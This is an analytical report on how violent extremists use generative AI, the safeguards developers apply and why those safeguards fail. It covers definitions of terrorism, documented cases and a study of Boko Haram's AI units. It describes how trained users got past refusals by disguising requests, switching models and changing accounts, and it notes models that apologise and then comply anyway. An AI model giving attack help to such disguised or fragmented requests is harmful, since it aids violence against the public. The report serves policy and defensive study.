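# Extremist misuse of generative AI: the limits of developer safeguards and how misuse is detected after release

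## Background: the users, the tools and the points where a safeguard can act

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer typed questions on almost any subject. Violent extremists also use these systems, for purposes ranging from translating propaganda to preparing attacks. Developers, the companies that train the models and set the terms of use, forbid this in their published rules, train the models to refuse such requests, and watch for people who try anyway. How much these measures can achieve depends on who is using the model and how they access it.

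### Who counts as a violent extremist

A violent extremist is a person or group, including a terrorist group, that supports or uses violence for an ideological cause. The definition is hard to apply because governments disagree about what counts as terrorism, and even more about what counts as extremism.

States have tried to agree on a definition of terrorism since the 1930s. According to *Defining terrorism*, a guide for parliaments (Castillo, 2026), the League of Nations drew up a convention with a definition in 1937, but only the government of British India ratified it and it never came into force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to punish terrorist acts, although there was still no agreed definition, and states wrote their own. Castillo cites the legal scholar Ben Saul, who found more than a hundred definitions in treaties, national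 laws and academic works.

Saul, now the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed a narrow definition of terrorism in January 2026. According to Tlhacoane (2026), in *Human Rights Council*, it covers serious crimes that intentionally cause death, serious injury or hostage-taking, aim to terrorise the public or coerce a government, and serve a political or ideological purpose. It exempts protest that does not intentionally kill or seriously injure, and fighting that respects the laws of war. Fuhrer (2026), in *HRC61ST*, reports that the definition still met objections at the UN Human Rights Council in March. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted an exemption for people resisting occupation, and Algeria recalled that its own liberation movement had once been labelled terrorist. Saul would also leave out religious motives, because naming them stigmatises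 believers, but Castillo's definition, proposed the same year, includes them.

The term "extremism" is even looser without the word "violent". ODIHR (2025), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, treats violent extremism as directly connected with violence, and warns that laws against "extremism" can punish opinion. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights impact of policies and practices* (2020), an earlier Special Rapporteur called even the definition of violent extremism "opaque and deeply contested", and cited climate campaigners as an example of non-violent groups on official lists of extremists. A developer that wrote its rules around "extremism" would face the same problems, and would wrongly flag many harmless users or messages as dangerous (false positives).

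Technology companies have to decide what counts as terrorism or violent extremism. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, requires its members to prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity but does not impose a single definition. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions and describes how companies rely on definitions, government lists of banned groups, and behavioural indicators such as recruitment or the glorification of attacks. Lists give a company legal backing but are little help with people who belong to no group. GIFCT's shared database of digital fingerprints of extremist images and videos began in 2017 with material from people and groups on a UN sanctions list. GIFCT widened it after the 2019 attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, when the gunman broadcast the killing.

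Lists can also be challenged in court. In February 2026 the British High Court found the government's ban on the protest group Palestine Action unlawful, according to Xinhua's *Britain court upholds ban on Palestine Action as terrorist group*. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban in June, as ABC News' *UK’s ban on Palestine Action was lawful, Court of Appeal says* (2026) reported. A developer that copies the British list therefore adopts a disputed designation. In 2022 a GIFCT working group advised companies to define terrorism themselves and not to rely on lists alone, according to VOX-Pol's *The Interoperability of Definitions of Terrorism and Violent Extremism*.

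### Groups, supporters, lone attackers and the violence-fixated

Organised groups have members, leaders and often people whose job is propaganda. Online supporters translate and spread material around these groups, without necessarily having any contact with them. Lone attackers take their cause from such material and act without orders. Other people are fixated on violence itself and have no identifiable ideology. Much of the evidence about chatbots and attacks concerns lone attackers and people fixated on violence. They have no organisation to train them, so a chatbot could in principle matter more to them than to a member of an established group.

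The line between the two is blurred. Political Quarterly quotes Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, as saying that some aspiring attackers have "only a tenuous grasp" of the beliefs they claim to hold. The British government had to confront the question after a 17-year-old murdered three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance club in Southport on 29 July 2024. Just Security reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, described a new threat from loners "sometimes inspired by traditional terrorist groups" but fixated on extreme violence for its own sake.

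Prevent, the British programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism before they commit a crime, received roughly 10,200 reports in the year to September 2025, according to LBC. Of these, 56 per cent concerned someone with no identified ideology. Another 818, or 8 per cent, fell into a separate category for fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks. The reports are worries raised by teachers, doctors, relatives and others, so they do not measure how many people are dangerous. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the continuing rise in the second category is in all likelihood due to greater awareness since the Southport attack.

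In April 2026 the Home Secretary told Parliament that planning an attack without an ideology was not a crime in itself, unlike planning a terrorist attack (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In its *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), the Home Office promised legislation to close this gap in the law and accepted the inquiry's main criticism, that no organisation had taken ownership of the risk the attacker posed.

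American officials have instead broadened the idea of ideology to cover such cases. In 2025 the FBI introduced the category of "nihilistic violent extremists", whose political, social or religious goals derive mainly from "a hatred of society at large". According to Lawfare, this is a subset of the official category of domestic violent extremists. Critics in Just Security argue that the definition is too broad and still misses much of the violence it is meant to describe.

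Strictly speaking, a person with no ideology is not a violent extremist. A developer's ban on planning violence still applies to such a person, because it covers any motive, but a detection system that looks for slogans, symbols and the names of banned groups will miss anyone whose messages contain none of these.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Further training on example answers and on ratings of its own answers teaches the model to respond usefully to questions.

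When a user sends a message, the software passes the model the conversation so far, usually preceded by standing instructions that the user does not see. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can get different answers.

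Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful. It makes refusals likely but never certain, because it shifts the probabilities of the model's responses rather than installing a list of forbidden topics. A jailbreak is any way of wording or arranging requests that makes a model answer what it was trained to refuse. The model also has only the text it is given, so it cannot check a user's claim to be a researcher.

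A classifier is an automated system that sorts messages or accounts by whether they appear to break a rule. It is separate from the model's own tendency to refuse, and it can run alongside a conversation without taking part in it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, which the company has instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations.

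### Four ways of reaching a model

Most people use the developer's own consumer app, through an account on a website or phone. The developer can see both the account and the conversations, within its own limits on how long it keeps conversations and who may read them.

A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's reply. The developer knows which customer holds the account but may not know who wrote the text. It is even less likely to know when the customer is a company, such as a tutoring service, that sells its own product built on the model. The product's users have accounts with that company, not with the developer, and may not know whose model they are using.

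An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs it on their own computer sends the developer nothing.

### The sequence of safeguards

The first safeguard is the usage policy, the developer's published rules on how its models may be used. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists terrorism, violence and weapons development among the prohibited uses. Developers then use refusal training to try to make the model follow the rules. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, without operational detail. Before release, developers test whether the training works.

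Classifiers let Anthropic intervene during a conversation by adding instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, by stopping the model from replying. They have to process trillions of fragments of text without being too expensive to run or interfering with harmless users, which limits how strict they can be.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many messages. OpenAI says that one message may seem harmless while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse. One Anthropic method summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level signs of trouble. Anthropic applies it to potentially harmful hacking and to Claude's operation of computers. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations or accounts that need a closer look. Trained staff then read the surrounding conversation and decide whether to dismiss the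 flag, act on it or pass it on for deeper investigation.

A ban ends the account. OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and users can appeal. A developer can go further and make a referral, which means choosing to give the police information about a user without being asked. OpenAI makes referrals when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

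The table shows what usually remains of each safeguard under each form of access. It assumes that the model runs on the developer's servers unless it has been downloaded. Individual contracts may differ.

| Safeguard | Developer's own app | Programming interface | Another company's product | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the company's contract | Licence terms at most, hard to enforce |
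| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone alters the model |
| Blocking during a conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the developer or the company | Only if the person running it adds it |
| Account monitoring | Of each user | Of each customer | Company sees its users; developer sees the company's traffic | No |
| Human review | Yes | Where the contract allows | Divided between the two | No |
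| Ban | Of the user | Of the customer | Company can ban the user; developer can cut off the company | No |
| Referral | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only the customer's identity is known | Mostly up to the company | No |

A safeguard may cover only the developer's own products. Anthropic, for example, checks uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material, but describes doing so only on its first-party products.

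### An invented case

Robin, an invented user, supports a group that the government has banned. Robin asks a consumer chatbot app to translate a slogan. Some weeks later, Robin uses the same account to ask for help with an attack.

The usage policy plainly forbids the second request, but it is less clear whether it forbids the first. A journalist, a content moderator or a student might want the same slogan translated, and whether a rule against promoting violent extremists applies depends on what Robin means to do with it. The model cannot determine this, and it would probably translate the slogan, perhaps with a note on where it comes from. Refusing everyone who asks would stop very few supporters and many people with ordinary reasons.

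A well-trained model should refuse the later request. If Robin finds a jailbreak, the model may not refuse, but the classifier could still catch the request or the reply. The classifier may already have flagged the slogan if it was on a blocklist, but there was little to act on at that stage.

Account monitoring is the first point at which the developer can consider the two messages together. Seen together, the translation looks like a sign of sympathy, and the request for help looks less like curiosity or fiction. This works only if the developer still has the first conversation, or at least a record of the flag. A human reviewer can also read the messages in between, which may show that Robin was writing a novel or growing angrier from week to week. The reviewer still cannot see Robin's life offline, including whether Robin has any means to carry out an attack.

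Banning Robin is then the easy decision. The ban cuts off this account, but it also stops the developer from seeing what Robin does next, unless Robin returns under another account that the developer recognises. Deciding whether to refer Robin to the police is harder, because Robin has named no place or date. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of planned violence, but someone still has to judge whether the danger is imminent and credible. The police might have information about Robin that would settle the question, but the developer does not have it.

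If Robin had used another company's product, the developer might have received both messages without knowing that the same person sent them. If Robin had used a downloaded model, the developer would have received neither message. And if Robin had been fixated on violence without supporting a group, there would have been no slogan to translate, and the request for help might have been the first warning anyone received.

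## Judging the threat: what extremists have used AI for and how much it helped

To decide what to forbid or watch for, a developer needs to know what violent extremists do with its models and whether the models make them more dangerous. There is now a fair amount of public evidence about what extremists do with the models, but much less about how much the models help them, mostly because few people outside the developers and the police have seen the conversations.

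The known uses fall into three groups: propaganda and translation, recruitment, and planning or technical help.

### Propaganda and translation

Over the past three to four years, groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda have used AI mainly to make propaganda, according to the German broadcaster DW's article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist spaces.

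One of the clearest cases comes from Islamic State's Khorasan branch, based mainly in Afghanistan. After the March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, the branch used AI to produce fake news bulletins. Two months later, after an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, another video featured a synthetic newsreader. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a synthetic presenter helps the people who make such videos because the authorities have no real presenter to identify.

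Extremist groups also use AI for work that once required translators and designers. Police Chief Magazine's *Confronting Terrorist Innovation* describes Islamic State using it to write in several languages for Western audiences. The monitoring group MEMRI found jihadist groups using AI to turn existing texts into audio and to make posters and music videos, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Lone attackers have also used AI for writing. DW reported that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help.

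In all these cases AI made the material cheaper and quicker to produce. Whether it helped the material reach or persuade more people is much less clear. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an analysis of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025, which found AI-generated content in only around 2 per cent of them. CSIS says that most terrorist propaganda fails anyway, and that AI does not change the competition for attention.

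### Recruitment

There is more evidence that extremist groups are preparing to use AI for recruitment than that it has brought them recruits. CSIS reports that Islamic State's Khorasan branch has held AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, and that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda wrote a guide to using chatbots to radicalise potential recruits. DW reports that the Islamic State outlet Voice of Khorasan published its own guidance on AI in 2025. Police Chief Magazine also mentions fake online personas. None of these sources identifies anyone who joined a group because of AI.

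Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that there "isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causally creating more terrorists". She is more concerned about chatbots that agree too readily with users' grievances, which can push them towards violence before any planning starts. No recruiter is involved, and the user may never make a request that a developer forbids.

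Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that people in conflict zones used to contact sympathisers on social media, urge them to attack and coach them. Dass does not think chatbots have replaced these "virtual planners", but he said some lone attackers now go to ChatGPT for similar support.

### Planning and technical help

Reports of AI use in attack planning became much more common in 2025. Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) draws on their own database of plots and attacks from that year. The extract republished by Small Wars Journal describes people using AI to learn about subjects from explosives to secrecy, create pictures of the attack they had in mind, and refine their tactics through step-by-step conversation. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational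 AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

The cases differ a good deal in what AI did and in how well anyone has established it:

- **New Orleans, January 2025.** An attacker inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people on Bourbon Street. MEMRI lists the attack as a case of AI use. Broekaert and Clarke describe him using smart glasses to scout the area beforehand. Glasses with a camera can film a street without any help from generative AI, so this case says little about chatbots.
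- **Las Vegas, January 2025.** A man died by suicide in an explosion. GNET lists this among the emerging examples of generative AI supporting offline violence, in this case by playing a part in the planning.
- **Delhi, November 2025.** In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet over a bombing in the city. According to CSIS, it reportedly states that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. This is an allegation by prosecutors, but a specific one.
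- **Montreal, August 2026.** Police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, ICCT reports, but have released few other details.

### What the incident tracker counts

The most widely quoted figures come from Tech Against Terrorism's tracker. The organisation's press release of 1 July 2026, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, reports more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

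To be included, a case must be public, and AI must have "acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence". On a plain reading, this excludes groups that only made propaganda. It includes mass killings with no ideological motive, so the total covers more than violent extremists. The wording sets no minimum for how much the AI helped, so a person who spent weeks working through technical problems with a chatbot would qualify, and so might one who asked it a few logistical questions.

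Deaths linked to AI were not necessarily caused by it. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for a bus timetable and then kills ten people with a weapon he already owned. If the timetable counts as operational assistance, all ten deaths are linked to AI, though they would probably have happened without it. In another attack, the chatbot's advice might have made a bomb work, in which case it helped cause most of the deaths. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to estimate what the attacker would have done without AI, which a count of cases doesn't include. The Delhi bombing shows the difficulty. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism treats the bombing as AI-assisted, but the accused had allegedly been learning from YouTube as well.

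The distinction can easily get lost as figures are repeated. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* describes AI's role as "pivotal" and says that it resulted in deaths, but the tracker does not support so strong a claim. The OECD text is an AI-written entry in an incident monitor that the organisation says does not represent its official views.

### The Cambridge study of Boko Haram

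Most of these cases involve individuals. The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from *God has helped us, and so will AI*, Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the study, whose title quotes a former commander, on 10 July 2026.

Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of two rival factions of the same movement, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools the factions used.

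The interviewees described an organised system in which foreign operatives trained selected ISWAP commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. The operatives gathered around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters at one point, and also supplied laptops and help with accounts. JAS got its own trainers through different contacts. Both factions then set up AI units, each with five to 20 people according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, which put them to a model and sent back the answer.

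The units asked about captured weapons, explosives, tactics and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. One former fighter said that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough. Others said that their bombs had become more powerful. Trained users described refusals as manageable. When a model refused, they disguised the purpose of the request, tried a different model or changed accounts.

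Earlier research could not have found most of this. Until the study, experts had worked mainly from traces that such groups leave online, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Those traces are largely propaganda, because that is what the groups publish. An earlier GNET article had called the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa "emerging, with little sophistication". Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and could reach people who had seen what the group did in private. Graig Klein, a terrorism scholar at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

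The study is good evidence that both factions used AI regularly and put people and money into it, but weaker evidence about what the models contributed. The interviewees were relying on memory, and a former member may exaggerate or repeat what a commander said. Interviews also cannot show what the models answered, as chat logs would. According to HSToday, Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. However, ASIS International quotes a stronger sentence from the study, about several AI improvements together enabling complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That is hard to reconcile with the more cautious statement, which fits the interviews better.

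Boko Haram may also be unusual, since the study calls it one of the most adaptable armed groups. Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because Islamic State spreads technical skills across its network.

Reports differ on when the interviews took place. France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The period the interviewees described matters more for judging safeguards. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report, they described 2023 and 2024, and one man could speak about 2025. Developers have released many models since then and say their safeguards are much better. The study does not test whether the same methods would still work.

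### One case in detail

The episode reporters have retold most often shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. Defensive trenches had stopped an ISWAP motorcycle assault on a Nigerian army base. A former member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked AI how to do it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that 18 fighters reportedly died practising the jump and eight mastered it, and that a later assault crossed the trenches.

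The database tentatively dates that assault to 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian news report from the time describes motorcyclists crossing trenches at Kukawa. The report does not mention AI. According to its headline, the state governor praised the military for a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram. If this is the same attack, the fighters crossed the trenches but still lost.

So the men got the idea from a film and learned the skill through practice, which killed more than twice as many of them as it trained. AI contributed something between the idea and the skill, but nobody has published the exchange that would show what. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but in this case the men still went through plenty of trial and error.

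The request is also hard for a developer to handle because, as Juelich told AFP, a question about jumping a motorcycle over a trench is not necessarily sinister.

### The dispute over uplift

Uplift means help with a harmful act beyond what the person could easily get without the model. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) reports that some terrorism scholars regard extremists' adoption of AI as "largely ad hoc and experimental" and the risk as overstated. Heath, who runs an AI safety company and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, disagrees and calls AI a force multiplier for terrorist groups.

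CSIS, which makes the fullest case for the cautious view, expects AI to make less capable attackers modestly more competent but to lead to few new kinds of attack. Terrorist groups prefer methods they know will work, because a failed experiment can expose or kill them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. Much of the information a chatbot can give is already online, and untrained attackers often fail because of problems that information does not fix, such as stress, inexperience and bad logistics.

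Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. He told DW that AI changes the "speed, ease and comprehensiveness", and compared a bomb-making manual with a bomb-making coach. Juelich similarly points to step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Graig Klein also calls AI a force multiplier, but says it makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026).

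Nobody quoted here thinks that chatbots are useless or that they hold secrets unavailable elsewhere. The disagreement is mainly over whether faster and clearer help matters much. By the definition above, it can. Someone who has a manual but cannot follow it does not have easy access to what it teaches, so an explanation they could follow would be uplift even if every fact in it were public. This weakens the argument that "it is all online". But those who see a serious threat still have to show that the explanation made a difference, and that a video or an experienced acquaintance would not have done as well.

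Most of the individual cases don't show that AI made an attack easier. In Pirkkala, ChatGPT helped with a manifesto, but nothing in DW's account suggests that it made the stabbing easier. The Delhi charge sheet comes closest, since it alleges that the accused was learning to build a device, but it names YouTube as well as ChatGPT. Determining which of them mattered would require his full chat history and a record of what else he watched and read.

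The Boko Haram interviews offer better evidence of uplift. Former members described specific gains, in stronger explosives and in attacks with smaller units, and some could compare results before and after using chatbots. But the same factions were receiving foreign trainers in those years, so the trainers, or simply experience, might have improved the attacks as much as the chatbots did.

An armed group may get more out of a mediocre answer than a beginner gets out of a good one. It has workshops, training grounds and, as the trench episode shows, a willingness to lose men while learning. One might expect a lone attacker to gain more from AI because he has no organisation to train him, but he also has nobody to test the advice, notice mistakes or replace him if something goes wrong. The public evidence is too thin to settle this, but it gives developers a reason to think about armed groups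 as well as isolated novices.

### The cases nobody sees

Almost every known individual case involves someone who carried out an attack or was caught by the police. Researchers know about Boko Haram's use of AI because some former members agreed to talk. Nobody knows how many violent extremists use AI, or how many have been stopped by a refusal or a ban.

The recorded cases could understate or overstate the threat. An attacker who used a downloaded model may leave no record with any company, and DW notes that security agencies often do not release details of how suspects used AI. But police tend to examine an attacker's devices closely. As more people use chatbots to look things up, police will find more chatbot histories, even if those conversations made no difference. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI "one way or another", but does not expect AI to lead to more attacks. The rise in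 recorded cases in 2025 could reflect growing danger, but it could also reflect more everyday use of chatbots and more thorough searches.

Known AI use makes up a small part of terrorism overall, though the comparison is rough. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025, while ICCT's eleven plots are spread over almost two years and two continents. The real share can't be determined without knowing how many of the other suspects' chat histories were examined.

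Successful safeguards are even harder to see. If a model refuses and the person gives up, there is no attack or arrest for a tracker to record. If the person then succeeds with another model, the tracker records the second model's failure but may omit the first one's refusal. So a list of incidents can show that safeguards sometimes fail, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Some of the missing information exists but is scattered among different groups. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies may see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports and researchers may have interviews, but that nobody has a safe way to combine them.

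Heath examined the frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out the most serious dangers they assess, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of the three treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's lists terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Much of what Boko Haram's units reportedly asked, such as how to maintain a captured gun or how many men to send on a raid, is far less serious than the dangers these frameworks cover. Whether a model answers such questions depends on the developer's ordinary usage policy and refusal training.

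## Setting rules and training refusals: why determined users still get answers

A usage policy sets out what users may do and gives the developer grounds for closing an account. Refusal training has much more effect on whether a model answers a particular request.

### What four developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have the shortest wording. They ban using the company's services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and, in a separate line, for developing, buying or using weapons of any kind. Planning an attack plainly falls under these bans, but the policies do not define terrorism or mention praise or support for terrorists. The terrorism clause is the same in the previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The November changes mainly concerned training rival models, protecting minors, and high-stakes uses.

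Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* forbids inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism, and separately forbids "material support" for organisations or individuals associated with either. Material support is a term from American criminal law for practical help such as money, training or services, whether or not the help is used in an attack. Someone who asks Claude to do a terrorist group's bookkeeping or build its website therefore breaks Anthropic's rules even if the conversation never mentions violence. The same request breaks OpenAI's rules only if the company reads "terrorism" to include everyday services to terrorists, or if the help counts as an "illicit" activity, which may depend on where the user lives.

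The wording of Anthropic's more explicit rule does not exclude some legitimate work. An aid worker who negotiates safe passage with an armed group, or a lawyer who prepares a suspect's defence, is also helping someone "associated with" violent extremism. Anthropic presumably does not mean to ban either.

Anthropic's ban on promoting terrorism is the clearest rule on praising it. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, as it stood in 2025, listed content "glorifying terrorism or terrorist organizations" among its prohibited examples. A poster celebrating a terrorist group was therefore clearly against OpenAI's rules, but someone writing a poem celebrating the same group had only the general ban on terrorism for guidance.

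Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating or distributing content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism". An earlier version also named the promotion of violent extremism. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language, adding no new policies and enforcing the existing ones as before. If that is right, Google still treats promotion as a breach, although a user who reads only the current clause might not realise it.

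A Meta spokesperson told AFP that the company's policies prohibit its AIs "from promoting or facilitating violent acts". That covers help with planning violence and at least some praise of it. The statement describes what the AI may do, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic address their rules to users.

These differences hardly matter to someone planning an attack, since all four companies forbid helping with one. They matter more to the online supporters who translate, illustrate and spread a group's material. The public rules vary most on propaganda, which is also the best-documented extremist use of AI.

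### Whom a rule deters

The usual penalty for breaking a usage policy is losing access. OpenAI warns of this and of unspecified "other penalties", and Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. A company that has built its product on Claude would lose a great deal from a ban, and a student with a year of saved work would lose something. But a ban is no threat to someone who expects to die in an attack next week, or who can open another free account in a few minutes.

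Anthropic forbids banned users to return through a new or borrowed account. But this rule also deters only people who expect Anthropic to recognise them, and Boko Haram's trained users changed accounts.

Even a user who values their account has little to fear from breaking the rules if nobody notices. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Automated systems can scan far more messages than people can, but they can still miss violations.

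A usage policy still gives a developer a basis for banning people and for answering their appeals. It also extends the developer's rules to people with whom it has no direct relationship. Anthropic's policy, for example, applies to the end users of other companies' products built on Claude, and OpenAI requires businesses to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Outsiders can also compare a published rule with what the model does. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* contrasts OpenAI's statement that it does not permit ChatGPT to generate violent content with a reporter's finding, in July 2025, that the chatbot had given detailed instructions for murder.

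### How refusal training works

A phrase such as "terrorism or violence" is not detailed enough to train a model on, so staff first have to specify which answers are acceptable. For example, they might allow the model to explain why a terrorist group split into factions and how its bombings affected an election, but not how the group made the bombs. Anthropic brings in outside specialists at this stage, including experts in terrorism and radicalisation, to find weaknesses. The company then tests its models with difficult requests and checks the answers against the policy. It uses the results to refine the policy, the training and the detection systems.

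The developer next needs a large collection of example requests, including some that plainly break the rules and others that are borderline. The collection also has to include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Without them, the model may learn to refuse requests that contain violent words, whatever the person wants.

For each request used in training, a person or another model writes or selects a preferred response. For a plainly harmful request this is a refusal, perhaps with an offer of something safer, and for a borderline one it may be a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred response to that request more probable. OpenAI used this kind of training on GPT-4, released in 2023. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024)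 quotes the company's technical report, which describes training the model to refuse some instructions, "such as direct requests for illicit advice". Direct requests are easier to train a model to refuse because they resemble one another and state what the person wants.

Developers can't write an example answer for everything people might ask, so they also train the model on comparisons. The model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters, or another model that follows the guidance, choose the best. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. The main model then answers a much larger set of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the main model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well.

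According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, many developers say they use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make their models less likely to break the developers' usage policies. Meta listed terrorism among the risks the method was supposed to reduce in Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023.

Tests before and after release reveal answers that training should have prevented. Anthropic can then change the reward model, so that the next round of training discourages such answers, or change a released model's standing instructions. Changing the instructions is quicker but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

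Refusal training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule, and the tendency is strongest for requests that resemble the training examples. How the model treats an unfamiliar request depends on what it has generalised from those examples, which developers can't fully predict. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to consult the rules while reasoning. This helps with cases the examples did not cover, but consulting the rules is also a learned habit, so the model may not always do it, and it can apply the rules badly.

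Refusal training also leaves most of the model's earlier knowledge intact. A model that can explain fertiliser chemistry to a farmer or the history of a guerrilla war to a student has much of the knowledge that a violent extremist might want. A developer can filter some dangerous material out of the original training text, but can't remove chemistry or military history without making the model far less useful to everyone else.

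Because a model writes its answer piece by piece, starting with a refusal makes a full refusal likely but does not guarantee it. Sometimes the model apologises and then supplies the content anyway, which is called hedged compliance. Anyone who judged such a response by its first line would wrongly count it as a refusal.

When a chatbot refuses a request, safeguards other than the model's training may also contribute. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online harms AI audit technical brief* (2026) compares models reached through a programming interface with the consumer chatbots built on them, and treats the difference in safety as what the consumer product adds. A business that connects its own software to the model may therefore get less protection than the developer's own app provides, unless the business adds safeguards itself.

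### Why trained refusals fail

A model can't check who is asking or why, so developers have to decide in training how much weight it gives to the reasons people offer. If it gives them a lot, anyone can invent a good reason, but if it ignores them, an honest teacher gains nothing by explaining. A pharmacist who doubts a customer can ask for a prescription, while a chatbot can usually ask only for more text. Developers therefore choose something in between, which a determined user can exploit.

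Much of the work behind an attack is ordinary, such as travelling, budgeting and repairing equipment. Millions of people ask chatbots about these things every day, so training a model to refuse such questions would make it much less useful. The Boko Haram fighters' question about jumping a trench was similarly ordinary.

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to look for subtle warning signs across long conversations. This can work if the model has access to the revealing messages, but it works less well if the requests are spread over several accounts or companies' products. Boko Haram's AI units create the opposite problem, because one account may contain fragments of many people's plans, mixed with questions unrelated to violence.

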